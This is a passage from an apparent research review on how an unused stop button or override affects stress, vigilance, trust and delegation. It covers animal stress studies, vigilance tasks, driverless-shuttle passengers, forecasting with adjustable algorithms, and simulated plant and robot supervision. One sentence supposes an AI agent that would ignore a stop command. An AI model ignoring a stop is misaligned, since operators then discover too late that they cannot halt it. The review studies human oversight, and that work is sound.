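Monkeys with control had about the same cortisol levels as monkeys that heard no noise. Levels were significantly higher in monkeys that had never had control and in monkeys that had lost it. Past control therefore gave no lasting protection, at least by this measure.

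The two groups without control behaved differently, though. Monkeys that had lost control became more aggressive, while those that had never had it spent less time in contact with other monkeys. The hormone levels don't show which group was worse off, even if the first group's behavior looks like anger and the second's like helplessness. Monkeys can't be told what a control does, so those that had one presumably learned by using it. An operator who has never pressed her stop button might therefore feel its loss less.

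### Choosing a vigilance task

None of these experiments measured how well people watch for rare events. The closest evidence comes from *The role of choice in vigilance performance* (Dember, Galinsky and Warm, 1992), in which 80 students did a deliberately tedious task. A bar of light flashed on a screen every 1.5 seconds for 50 minutes. One flash in 40 was shorter than usual, and the students had to press a key whenever they saw one. In the easy version the short flashes lasted half as long as the others, and in the hard version they were about a fifth shorter.

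The researchers told 40 of the 80 students that they could choose the easy or the hard version, and 28 chose the easy one. The researchers ignored these choices and assigned the versions at random, so about half of the choosers probably got the version they hadn't asked for. The other 40 students received only instructions.

Detection fell over the session in both groups, but considerably less among the students who thought they had chosen. These students had no more false alarms than the others, so their smaller decline doesn't seem to be merely the result of pressing the key more freely. Dember and colleagues think the sense of choice made the students more committed to the task and so helped them persist.

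This is the best evidence that a feeling of control can reduce the vigilance decrement, but detection rates over the whole session didn't differ significantly between people with and without a choice. Men caught 70% of the signals in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, while women caught 53% and 57%, for an overall average of about 59%. Since the two groups had similar averages, the flatter decline in the group with a choice could mean that they caught more signals late in the session or that they caught fewer at the start.

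The students' choice was also very different from a stop control. They chose their task once, before the watch began, and had no more control than anyone else after the flashes started. Similarly, a worker's choice of the night shift tells us little about what she would do with a button that halts the machine.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Szalma and Hancock (2006), in *Performance, Workload, And Stress In Vigilance*, again let people choose between an easy and a hard task, but gave some of them the one they had not chosen. People who got their choice detected more signals than people who had no choice, although they found the work just as demanding and stressful. People who got the opposite of their choice did worse than those with no choice. Both effects were stronger when events appeared on the screen less often.

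Isard and Szalma (2015), in *The Effect Of Perceived Choice On Performance, Workload, And Stress*, gave participants a vigilance task in which they moved through a scene from a first-person view. Perceived choice made only a marginal difference to false alarms and frustration.

Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021), in *'I need a break'*, let some people choose the length of their rest break. Their detection still declined over time, as it did in people with an imposed break or no break. Those who chose gave fewer false alarms than those with an imposed break, but were also more cautious about reporting a signal. That caution has drawbacks as well as benefits for a supervisor, who may need to act before she is certain.

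An illusion of control is not always enough to motivate people. In *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017), students played a video game in which they charged weapons by pressing a key repeatedly. Choosing a weapon didn't reliably motivate them when the choice gave them no real control over the effort required, unless they had also experienced choices that did. If this applies to stop buttons, an unused button may benefit an operator more once she has tried similar ones and seen them work.

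### Finding out that a control doesn't work

The experiments suggest that if a supervisor presses a stop button she has trusted for years and the machine carries on, she may then do her job worse than if she had never had a button. People learned more slowly after losing a choice of words, and caught fewer signals after losing a choice of task. Results from the monkeys suggest that her stress would be at least as high as if she had never had control.

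The vigilance result is the most relevant of these, but the people whose choice Szalma and Hancock overruled may have done worse partly because they disliked the task. All of them got a task they didn't want, whereas some of the people with no choice presumably got the version they would have picked. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to ask people what they prefer without promising it to them, and then give some of them the opposite. Veitch did this with lighting and found that getting the least favourite kind made little difference, but people may mind a hard task more than lighting they dislike.

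Applying these results to a failed stop control is an extrapolation, because the participants had no machine to distrust and nobody was in danger. The experiments don't show whether a supervisor whose stop has failed would get frustrated and miss the next fault, watch the machine much more closely, or refuse to run it until somebody repairs the button.

The timing is different too. In the word experiment, people found out before they started learning the new pairs that their choice didn't count. An operator who has never pressed her button will probably find out during an emergency that it doesn't work, and so will someone supervising an AI agent that would ignore a stop command. The discovery can affect the operator's vigilance only after the button has failed to stop the first hazard.

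## Stop buttons and steering wheels in driverless vehicles

Unlike the students in the lighting and vigilance experiments, passengers in a driverless vehicle have a machine to trust, and they could get hurt if they trust it when they shouldn't. If an unused control raises trust anywhere, it should do so in these vehicles, and some researchers treat this effect as established.

### A claim with one source

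Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, describe a German project to build automated cars that estimate how far their users trust them and respond accordingly. They write that people generally trust automation more when they can overrule it, even if they never do so. Their only source for the effect of an unused override is a seven-page conference paper by Schaefer and Straub (2016), *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles? Removing the steering wheel and pedals*.

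Oetermann and colleagues don't mention what Schaefer and Straub compared, how many people took part or how large the difference was. Even with those details, one conference paper would be weak evidence for a general rule. Steering wheels are also an awkward way to test this rule, because removing the wheel and pedals not only takes away the passenger's means of overriding the vehicle but also makes the cabin look much less like a car's. Passengers might trust the vehicle less because it is unfamiliar, or more because they assume that no manufacturer would remove the wheel from a car that still needed one.

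A cleaner test would leave the wheel in every car and tell half the passengers that it is disconnected. Klein and colleagues did roughly this with their noise button, which everyone sat beside but only some people knew about. Most adults have practised steering for years, so even this test's result might not apply to a stop button on a shuttle.

Schaefer and Straub also worked on a driverless transport vehicle at Fort Bragg, a US Army base. For *Applied Robotics for Installations and Base Operations*, they and Foots collected opinions from 26 people, including passengers, bystanders and the vehicle's safety operators. They found that even brief exposure to such a vehicle can make people rate it as more trustworthy. But they didn't compare different controls, and the vehicle had a driver in the first phase and a safety operator in the second.

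In Research Live's *Put your trust in an automated car*, the researcher Lionel Robert describes a simulator study in which participants could take control from the car at any time, but none did. Robert adds that the simulated car never put them in danger, so they had little reason to take over. Because every participant had the override, the study can't show whether having it affected their trust.

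### Interviews with passengers

*Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of a real stop button in a driverless vehicle. Its 119 participants rode a small electric shuttle around an office campus in Berlin, on 62 rides in total. The shuttle followed a 1.5 km route at an average of 10 km/h, sharing the road with cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

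The law or the technology still required a safety steward on board, so the researchers introduced the steward as somebody taking minutes.

The disguise was meant to make passengers feel more on their own, but it may have failed whenever the steward had to steer around a parked bicycle.

The researchers told passengers that they could press the emergency button, and on 28 of the 62 rides somebody did. Those who pressed it told the interviewer that they wanted to see how the shuttle would react. The study therefore examines a stop control that people tried out and then mostly didn't need. This differs from a control that nobody has ever touched, because those passengers had seen the button work.

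Several of the shuttle's riders found the stop button reassuring. One liked having it in case something happened and thought it would be good for anxious people. Another said they didn't feel unsafe and mentioned, apparently as evidence, that they hadn't pressed it. Someone on the same ride, possibly the same person, still would not have trusted the shuttle's software on a public road.

Passengers worried more about other road users' safety than their own, averaging 2.57 and 1.68 respectively on a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 6. One passenger became nervous when a couple walked in front of the shuttle because "we don't have control over it", even though the shuttle had a working stop button. Perhaps the button didn't feel like control because the passenger couldn't tell whether the shuttle had detected the couple, and so didn't know whether to press it.

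Some people in these interviews found a stop button comforting, but the interviews can't show how much difference it made because every shuttle ride included one. Many passengers probably also liked the technology already, because Nordhoff and colleagues recruited them from earlier car-sharing and electric vehicle projects and from a meetup group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle.

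For *I'm curious, I'm open to it, I test it, I trust it!* (2021), Zoellick, Kluy and colleagues held four focus groups with 21 employees and students in early 2018, shortly before driverless buses arrived at two campuses of a Berlin hospital. One woman asked whether passengers could stop the bus if they saw a cat. When told they could, she said that this comforted her a lot and that she would start by looking for the button.

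Another woman in the group had been happy to ride until she heard about the button. She objected that anyone on board could use it to act on their sensitivities, and that a cat lover might stop the bus for a cat the bus had already detected. She said she wouldn't ride if everybody had access to the button.

The same woman had earlier compared the bus to a cable car, where passengers can press a button to call somebody if they get stuck. She seems to have approved of a button that reaches a person in charge but disliked one that gives every passenger control. Most laboratory experiments on control can't detect this objection because each participant has the button to themselves and, unlike a bus passenger, doesn't have to put up with anyone else's control.

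A man in the group wanted a human operator on board. He put the chance that the technology would work at 99.8%, but he remembered Chernobyl. When the interviewer revealed that an operator would ride along during the trial, he replied, "Thank God!"

### Experiments on passenger control

Interviews can't separate the effect of a control from people's existing attitudes. To do that, researchers have to vary the control and keep everything else the same, which the experiments on driverless vehicles only partly do.

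Waung, McAuslan and Lakshmanan (2021) varied what people read about driverless vehicles. The information emphasised either standards, regulation and research or how quickly manufacturers could get vehicles to market. People also read that passengers would have either a lot of control or a little. They were least willing to use the vehicles when the information emphasised speed to market and passengers would have little control.

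Waung and colleagues report that control affected people's intention to use the vehicles. In an article by her university, UM-Dearborn, Waung describes this as an effect on trust, and says that greater control made up for people's concerns about how quickly the vehicles were brought to market. The difference between intention and trust matters because, as with the self-parking car, a control can make people more willing to rely on a vehicle just by lowering the risk they perceive.

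"Control" in this experiment also meant both being able to take over from the vehicle and being able to choose its privacy settings. Some participants may have cared mostly about who could see where they had been. Participants only read about the vehicles, so none of them had an actual control to use or leave unused.

Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gave people working controls in virtual reality. Each of the 36 participants sat through three drives in the same order:

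| Drive | Length | Controls | Explanations from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 minutes | None | None |
| Second | 5 minutes | Two buttons | None |
| Third | 10 minutes | Two buttons | Spoken or written |

One button made the car more cautious for seven seconds. The other reversed whatever the car was doing, so a moving car stopped and a car that was stopping for an obstacle drove on. Both buttons were overrides, as the term is used here. Participants pressed them about seven times on average during the third drive.

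Avgousti concludes that the buttons significantly increased trust among people who viewed them positively. The conclusion rests on comparing the 17 participants who liked the buttons, who gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, with the other 19, who gave it 4.35. However, participants rated their trust in the car's driving only after the third drive, when everyone had the buttons, so the study has no trust rating from a drive without them.

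This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it doesn't show that the buttons raised anyone's trust. People who liked the car may have been more inclined to like everything in it, including the buttons. People who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation also tended to trust the car more, and they may have been the same people.

The participants' rankings of the drives are more informative. When Avgousti asked which drive had caused the least discomfort, 24 people preferred the one with only buttons to the one with no controls, and the other 12, a third of them, preferred the one with no controls. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15. This is some evidence that people tended to find the buttons comforting.

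The second drive may have made the buttons seem less helpful than they could be. Avgousti told participants to press them as often as they could, to learn how they worked, and pressing them too often could cause a minor collision. Some participants also found the buttons confusing or doubted that they did anything. On the other hand, participants were more familiar with the car by the second drive, which may have made them more comfortable with or without the buttons. One participant described the effect that Oetermann and colleagues have in mind, saying that the option to intervene "gave me peace of mind" although they hardly used it.

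In *When Three Share the Ride*, a 2026 study by Morkute and colleagues, 36 people rode through a virtual city in groups of three. On some drives the car was automated, and on others one of the three drove. Passengers held down a trigger whenever they lost trust in the car or the driver and released it when their trust returned. The trigger had no effect on the car.

Passengers trusted the human driver more than the automated car, with average scores of 4.60 and 3.90 out of 7. They had no more control over the driver than over the automation, so their own power to intervene can't explain the difference. The study suggests that seeing a human in control was enough to reassure them. Similarly, a woman in one of the Berlin focus groups felt safer on a plane because somebody in the cockpit could step in, but another participant pointed out that she couldn't see whether anyone was there.

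The automated car may also have driven worse. People in 11 of the 12 groups discussed its driving, including its speed and lane keeping, and people in eight groups commented on missing or unclear signals such as indicators. The researchers could have had a person secretly drive the "automated" car to find out whether passengers want a human in control or just better driving.

People held the trigger to register doubt. They held it most, about 5.6% of the time, during automated drives on which nothing dangerous happened. On automated drives with a roadblock and an overturned car, they held it about 2.5% of the time. If the trigger had been a stop button, the car might have stopped most often on the drives without danger. People would presumably be more reluctant to stop a car than to register doubt, but the result suggests that passengers' unease is a poor indicator of danger.

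### Unexpected stops

In a trial of a driverless shuttle in Utah, unexpected automatic stops lowered passengers' trust, even though stopping is usually the cautious thing to do.

The Berlin interviews suggest why. Passengers were pleased when the shuttle braked for something they could see, and some gave this as a reason for feeling safe. But one complained that it had stopped when nothing was there, and wanted to know why. An unexplained stop leaves passengers wondering whether the vehicle has detected something they missed or has made a mistake.

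Loss of trust in an automated car may be temporary. *The more you know* (2019) reports two driving simulator experiments in which trust grew over people's first interactions with an automated car, fell when the car malfunctioned or handed control back to the driver, and then recovered during the same course of interaction. In the second experiment, people who had been given more information about the system did not lose trust after a malfunction.

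When one passenger on a shared vehicle presses the stop button, the others feel a sudden stop that they didn't ask for and may not understand. The button could therefore raise the trust of the person who presses it and lower everyone else's, much as the woman in the focus group feared. Announcing that a passenger had stopped the bus might help, but it would also draw attention to how easily anyone can stop it.

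### Does control replace trust or create it?

A common theory of trust treats control as a substitute for trust, which contradicts the passengers who say that control helps them trust a vehicle. Lee and See's definition ties trust to vulnerability, and a passenger who can stop the bus at any moment is less vulnerable, so she has less need to trust it. Similarly, a landlord who holds a large deposit has less need to think about a tenant's character.

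The passengers' view also has theoretical support, since Schoeller and colleagues treat trust in a robot as a sense of control over it. But many passengers probably don't use the word "trust" as either theory does. Zoellick and colleagues suggest that what their participants called trust was a feeling of comfort, which more control or information would naturally increase.

Comments from two participants suggest that they wanted control more because they felt uneasy than because they had a low opinion of the vehicle. One woman wanted a button so that she could stop the bus for a cat, even though she agreed, when challenged, that the bus would recognise the cat by itself. One man was relieved to have an operator, although he thought the technology was almost certain to work. Still, a 0.2% chance of failure is one in 500, and if the failure could kill somebody, even a person who feels calm could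 reasonably want an operator.

Comfort may be only part of the answer, because control could also build trust over time. Another man in the focus groups said he wouldn't trust the bus at first but would gradually come to trust it by riding in it. A stop button might persuade someone like him to take the first ride, when he doesn't yet trust the bus enough to board without one. If the ride goes well, he has a reason to trust the bus itself. The Fort Bragg and simulator results fit this account, since trust tended to grow with experience in both cases.

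Researchers could test whether a stop button helps passengers build trust in the vehicle or only substitutes for that trust by giving some passengers the button for their first few weeks and then removing it. If it had helped build trust, they should keep riding and rate the vehicle about as highly as before. If it had only substituted for trust, many of them should stop riding. None of the studies above ran this test or followed passengers for long enough to find out.

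Trust questionnaires could also be more specific. A passenger who agrees that she trusts "the automated car" may mean its driving, or the car together with its stop button. Asking how likely the car is to brake by itself for a pedestrian would distinguish the two. An unused button can't improve the car's braking, so passengers with a button would be mistaken if they gave a higher answer than passengers without one.

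### Comfort and the duty to detect faults

For a passenger, comfort is a large part of what the vehicle is for. If a stop button lets passengers relax and read a book on the way to work, it helps them somewhat even if they never press it and wouldn't notice a fault. The same relaxation could be dangerous in a person whose job is to watch the road, such as the safety operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

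None of these studies measured whether having a control made people better or worse at detecting faults. In the Berlin shuttle, that was the job of the steward, who was pretending to take minutes, but Nordhoff and colleagues studied the passengers. The passengers' ratings of worry therefore don't show whether a button makes stewards more watchful. Although low worry is a good result for passengers, in a steward it could be a sign of inattention.

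People can also feel reassured by an override that they lack the skill to use safely. Oetermann and colleagues argue that the option to overrule automation raises trust, but warn that using it can threaten road safety, because people who haven't been driving may not know enough about the situation to take over. They propose letting passengers influence the car indirectly, by expressing wishes about how it drives. This might preserve the feeling of control without letting a startled passenger grab the wheel, but it would be little use to a supervisor, who needs a control for when the automation is wrong.

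In self-driving cars that rely on the driver to take over in an emergency, the driver is a passenger for most of the journey and then, with little warning, a supervisor. The steering wheel makes people willing to ride in the car, but they may not be able to use it in time. Shan Bao, a human factors specialist quoted by UM-Dearborn, said that some manufacturers were thinking seriously about abandoning such cars because drivers might not be alert enough or react fast enough to take over after a long period of inattention.

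## Forecasters who may adjust an algorithm

Most of the studies of passengers measured how people felt about a vehicle. Forecasting experiments come closer to measuring delegation. Participants earn money for accurate predictions and choose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. In this research, an algorithm can be any fixed formula for making predictions. Some participants can change the algorithm's predictions if they choose to use it, which is a limited form of override.

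Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran the best-known of these experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they looked for a way to get people to use algorithms that forecast better than they do. In 2015, they had found that most people would rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. Once people had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They suspected that people can't tolerate errors they know are coming, and that letting them correct some of those errors might help.

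### Predicting test scores

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if the forecasts that counted were within 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles of error.

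Most participants had to choose at the start whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. Participants who chose the model had to use its forecasts unchanged in one group, could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles in another, and could change 10 of the 20 by any amount in a third. A fourth group didn't have to choose. They saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

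The second experiment had 816 participants, recruited online, and a maximum bonus of 50 cents. It kept the 10-percentile limit and added limits of 5 and 2 percentiles.

| Experiment | Permitted change | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | none |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.71 |
| First | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
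| Second | None | 47% | none |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

Far more people chose the model when they could change its forecasts, and the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The researchers acknowledge that a limit of 1 percentile, or of 20, might have given a different result. In a supplementary experiment, they varied how many forecasts people could change and found much the same.

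People who could make changes also had smaller errors and earned more. This was because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did, and not because their changes improved its forecasts.

The third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the preference persists with experience. For the first ten forecasts, the researchers assigned people to use the model unchanged, to change it by up to 10 percentiles, or to change it freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, and those with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit. But people who had to use the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than people who could change it freely.

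Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of the people who had been able to make changes in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had already used it unchanged. Having an override may therefore make people more willing to give it up. However, the people who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on their own judgement. The others may have given up the override because they had learned how hard the task was.

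### Why would 2 percentiles matter?

The right to change a forecast by 2 percentiles was worth almost nothing in this task. Someone who used it perfectly would have cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and both errors earn the same 20-cent bonus. Participants probably didn't work this out, but the result fits the researchers' conclusion that people want some control over the outcome and care less about how much they have.

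The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Before choosing, participants had to type out a sentence describing their condition, so people without an override typed that they would not be able to change the model's estimates, which could have put them off using it. Because everyone read about changes before choosing between the model and their own forecasts, the experiments can't separate the appeal of having an override from the annoyance of being explicitly refused one. A supervisor whose machine has no stop button may never have thought about one, and so may not feel that annoyance.

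The preference also extends to forecasts made by people, so people seem reluctant to commit to any forecast they can't change. In another supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the forecasts of an earlier participant instead of the model's. Letting people change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the earlier participant's from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%.

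### Replications and extensions

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 157 students at a German university, who forecast a share price. The share who chose the algorithm rose from 44% when they couldn't influence it to 69% when they could change its forecasts by up to €5, on a price averaging €100. The average error was €13.40 for those who used the algorithm unchanged, €13.52 for those who chose it and could change it, and €18.28 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Letting people make changes therefore barely reduced the algorithm's accuracy, and overall accuracy improved considerably because more people used it.

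A third group could influence the algorithm only once, by setting how much weight it gave to market sentiment, and 58% of them chose to use the algorithm. This wasn't significantly more than 44%, and Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. They may be right, but with only about 50 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 69% could easily be chance.

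Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found almost the same effect with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The share choosing the model rose from 51% to 74% when participants could change its predictions by up to 50 bikes, and the average error of the whole group fell from 128 bikes to 110. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust a model slightly seems to make them more willing to use it than explaining it does, at least when they see the explanation only once, before the task.

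In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played competing sellers in five games, each with many rounds. The seller with the lower price got all the customers. Participants could set prices themselves or adopt an algorithm that had learned to charge 4, the most profitable price for the two sellers together, and to cut its price briefly if the other seller undercut it. They adopted it 53% of the time when that meant letting it set every price for the whole game, and 82% of the time when they could override it in any round. Adoption fell with experience, by about 5 percentage points a game without the override and 2 points with it.

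These adoption rates overstate how far people relied on the algorithm, because those who adopted it could still override it at will. With the override, both sellers had adopted the algorithm in 62% to 72% of markets. If they had followed it, the price in those markets would have stayed at 4. But the average price across all markets with the override was about 2.2 in the last game, compared with 3.1 among people who had no algorithm. The lower price hurt the sellers, though it would benefit real customers. People's acceptance of the 2-percentile limit in the test-score experiment is better evidence of delegation, because it left them almost no control.

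Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect using the same test-score task. Their 292 participants chose between forecasts from the statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. This doesn't contradict the larger effects, because participants had to choose one of the two sources, and the option to change forecasts applied to both. The experiment shows whether an override makes people favour algorithms over other people, but not whether it makes them delegate work they would otherwise do themselves.

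Studies have found algorithm aversion less consistently than they have found a benefit from an override. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found very little aversion in two experiments on managerial forecasting, although people were more likely to notice when a human outperformed an algorithm than the reverse.

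But people still ignore a lot of good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an aircraft-identification task in which members of the general public rejected correct advice at a rate of about 45%, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, at a rate of 44%. Both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice needn't reflect a dislike of algorithms, since people tend to discount advice from other people too.

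### How often people used the override

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people changed 63% of the forecasts they received, and the published figures imply that only 3 of the 184 people with an override never used it. Three is far too few to show how an unused override affects people. Comparing even a larger group with people who had no override would be misleading, because people who never change a forecast may have been more trusting, or less interested, from the start.

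Dietvorst and colleagues report the average size of the changes but not how many people made none, though this could be counted from their published data. The averages are about half the limit or more, which suggests that most people who chose the model used their override at least sometimes.

These changes often made the forecasts worse. Sele and Chugunova found an average error of 18.0 percentiles when people could make changes and 17.4 when they couldn't. People changed 60% of the forecasts that were furthest off, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the forecasts that were furthest off. The researchers conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". This seems a little harsh, as participants had no information that the model lacked and received no feedback. A forecast was probably far off because the student had done surprisingly well or badly, and nothing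 on the screen would have shown that.

Workers may adjust an algorithm's decisions better when they have information it lacks. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company whose AI system sets the stock levels for its vending machines. Some workers couldn't override the system, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the planned stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because the workers chose better products to override.

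The limit on overrides seems to have made workers more selective, and a stop control might do the same if the machine is slow to restart. It might also make people too selective, as Herrmann fears. The vending experiment can't show whether it would, because a worker who wasted an override lost only one of two, while an operator who stops a plant unnecessarily may lose a day's production.

Managers at the online fashion retailer Zalando have a role closer to supervision. Algorithms price the vast majority of products, while the managers monitor the prices and can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how the managers' interventions affect the company's commercial performance. The experiments don't measure how the power to intervene affects the managers' attention.

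### From changing forecasts to stopping machines

The forecasting experiments are good evidence that an override can increase delegation. People in the test-score, share-price and bike-rental experiments decided whether to use the algorithm before they had changed any of its forecasts, so they were responding to the availability of the override rather than the experience of using it. This part of the evidence applies best to a stop control.

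But the forecasters also expected to use their adjustments. Someone who accepts a model because she can improve each forecast a little may not accept a machine because she can stop it in an emergency. A stop is more powerful than a 2-percentile change, but she may never need it, whereas she can adjust 20 forecasts. The size of the allowed change hardly mattered, so people seem to value control out of proportion to its usefulness. That gives some reason to expect that a stop control would increase delegation too, but this is an extrapolation because the experiments offered nothing like an emergency stop.

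In the earlier example, more delegation could raise the total number of harms. Here it reduced errors, because either a participant or the model had to make every forecast, and the model was better at it than most participants. If a stop button persuades people to hand work to a machine that does it worse than they do, more delegation would increase errors.

Offering people control also doesn't necessarily lead them to delegate completely. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people could delegate fully to an AI system, use it but verify its work, or reject its help. They verified its work in 59% of trials and delegated fully in only 12%. Even when they rated their trust in it as high, they verified its work or rejected its help 79% of the time. An override might similarly attract people who would otherwise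 have done the work themselves, without reducing the care taken by those who already delegate.

The experiments provide little evidence about vigilance after people delegate. Each forecast appeared on its own page, and nothing happened until the participant entered an answer, much as with an approval prompt. Participants couldn't miss a forecast by looking away, and they could take as long as they liked to change it. The model was also wrong nearly every time, usually by a noticeable amount, while a supervisor's machine may work properly for months. Dell’Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system gets better. If so, how people use an override on a mediocre forecasting model is a poor guide to how they watch a very reliable machine.

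A modified version of the bike-rental task could test vigilance. The model's predictions would appear one after another without waiting for an answer. Nearly all would be sensible, but a few would be clearly wrong, such as 900 rentals on a stormy night. Participants would press a key whenever they spotted a mistake. Half would know that the key cancelled the prediction, and the other half that it only recorded what they had seen. The researchers could then compare how many mistakes each half caught.

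## Operators who can override simulated plants, robots and drones

Unlike a forecasting model, which pauses until its user responds, a dairy's pump keeps running even when the operator isn't looking. Psychologists and engineers have therefore used simulated plants, aircraft and robots to study how well people watch automation and when they take over from it. Almost everyone in these experiments had an override, so the results are better evidence of how people use one than of how having one affects them.

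### When operators take over

For *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sent raw milk through a heater. If the milk was too cool, a three-way valve sent it round again, and if it got too hot, it went to waste. Operators could leave the pump on automatic or set its rate themselves, and could switch between the two at any time. Manual control of the pump was an override because the rest of the plant kept running.

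The researchers gave the pump faults that sometimes made it deliver more or less milk than it was set to deliver, and sometimes made its display show the wrong rate. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

Muir and Moray also found that the more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. If a stop button raises trust, it might therefore reduce monitoring, even if nobody thinks of the button as a substitute for attention. However, Muir and Moray varied how well the pump worked, not how much control the operators had. Operators have good reason to distrust a bad pump and to watch it closely, so low trust and close monitoring would occur together even if operators based their monitoring only on the pump's record. The experiments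 don't show that people would monitor less if something other than the pump's performance raised their trust.

John Lee and Moray published further experiments on a similar plant in 1992 and 1994. In the 1992 study, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually. In the 1994 study, Lee and Moray also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Operators generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when the opposite was true. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how people used the plant's three automatic controllers.

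An operator may therefore leave an override unused because she trusts the machine or because she doubts herself. If the pump develops a fault, trust may keep her from noticing it, and self-doubt may make her hesitate even if she does.

Long disuse could also change the comparison. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the decay of manual skills among the problems caused by removing people from direct control. An operator who notices that her skills have faded may become even less willing to take over, while one who doesn't notice may take over confidently and do it badly. A stop control avoids part of this problem because pressing it takes no skill at running the plant. But the operator may still need that skill afterwards if somebody has to keep the milk from spoiling while the automation is off.

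Later experiments on the simulated plant support some of these findings better than others. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the plant and tested 12 male students, who used automatic control more often than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's operators. Across Lee's experiments, system failures had relatively small effects on trust in process control, and trust lost after a fault could return once the machine ran without errors.

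The experiments also produced conflicting findings about what operators' trust in the plant depends on. Muir and Moray found that it depended first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. This conflict led Long, Lee and colleagues to run the experiment again in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2020).

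In this theory, faith goes beyond what a person has seen the machine do. An operator who has never pressed a stop button, or seen anyone else press it, can trust it only on faith. If people trust machines mostly because of their past performance, as Lee's results suggest, a button that has never been used may add less to trust than the passengers' comments about shuttles imply.

### Interrupting a robot

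Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied supervisors who have other work to do. Eleven college students watched a simulated robot fetch groceries from shelves while they tried to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on another screen. On each of 60 trials, the robot either asked for help or started by itself, in which case the student could let it continue or interrupt and fetch the item with a joystick. When left alone, the robot succeeded 96% of the time if its path was clear and 75% of the time if something was in the way.

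The student and robot earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure and got nothing for an interruption. On the harder trials, leaving the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, so a student who couldn't tell whether a particular attempt was going wrong did better never to interrupt. Each interruption also made students miss their target for tracking the ball, which was their other task.

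After each trial, students rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.37 after a success, 6.60 after a failure and 6.17 after an interruption. Students who interrupted may have trusted the robot less to begin with, so these averages don't show that using the override damages trust more than seeing the robot fail. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this. Based on its estimates, a trust rating of 7 would fall to about 6.3 after an interruption and to about 6.0 after a failure on a hard trial, but would rise to about 7.2 after a success on a hard trial.

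Interrupting would plausibly lower trust somewhat, because a student who takes over never learns whether the robot would have succeeded and so gets no evidence against her doubts. Someone who leaves an override unused sees what the machine does without help.

The researchers also estimated the chance that a student would let the robot continue on a hard trial:

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

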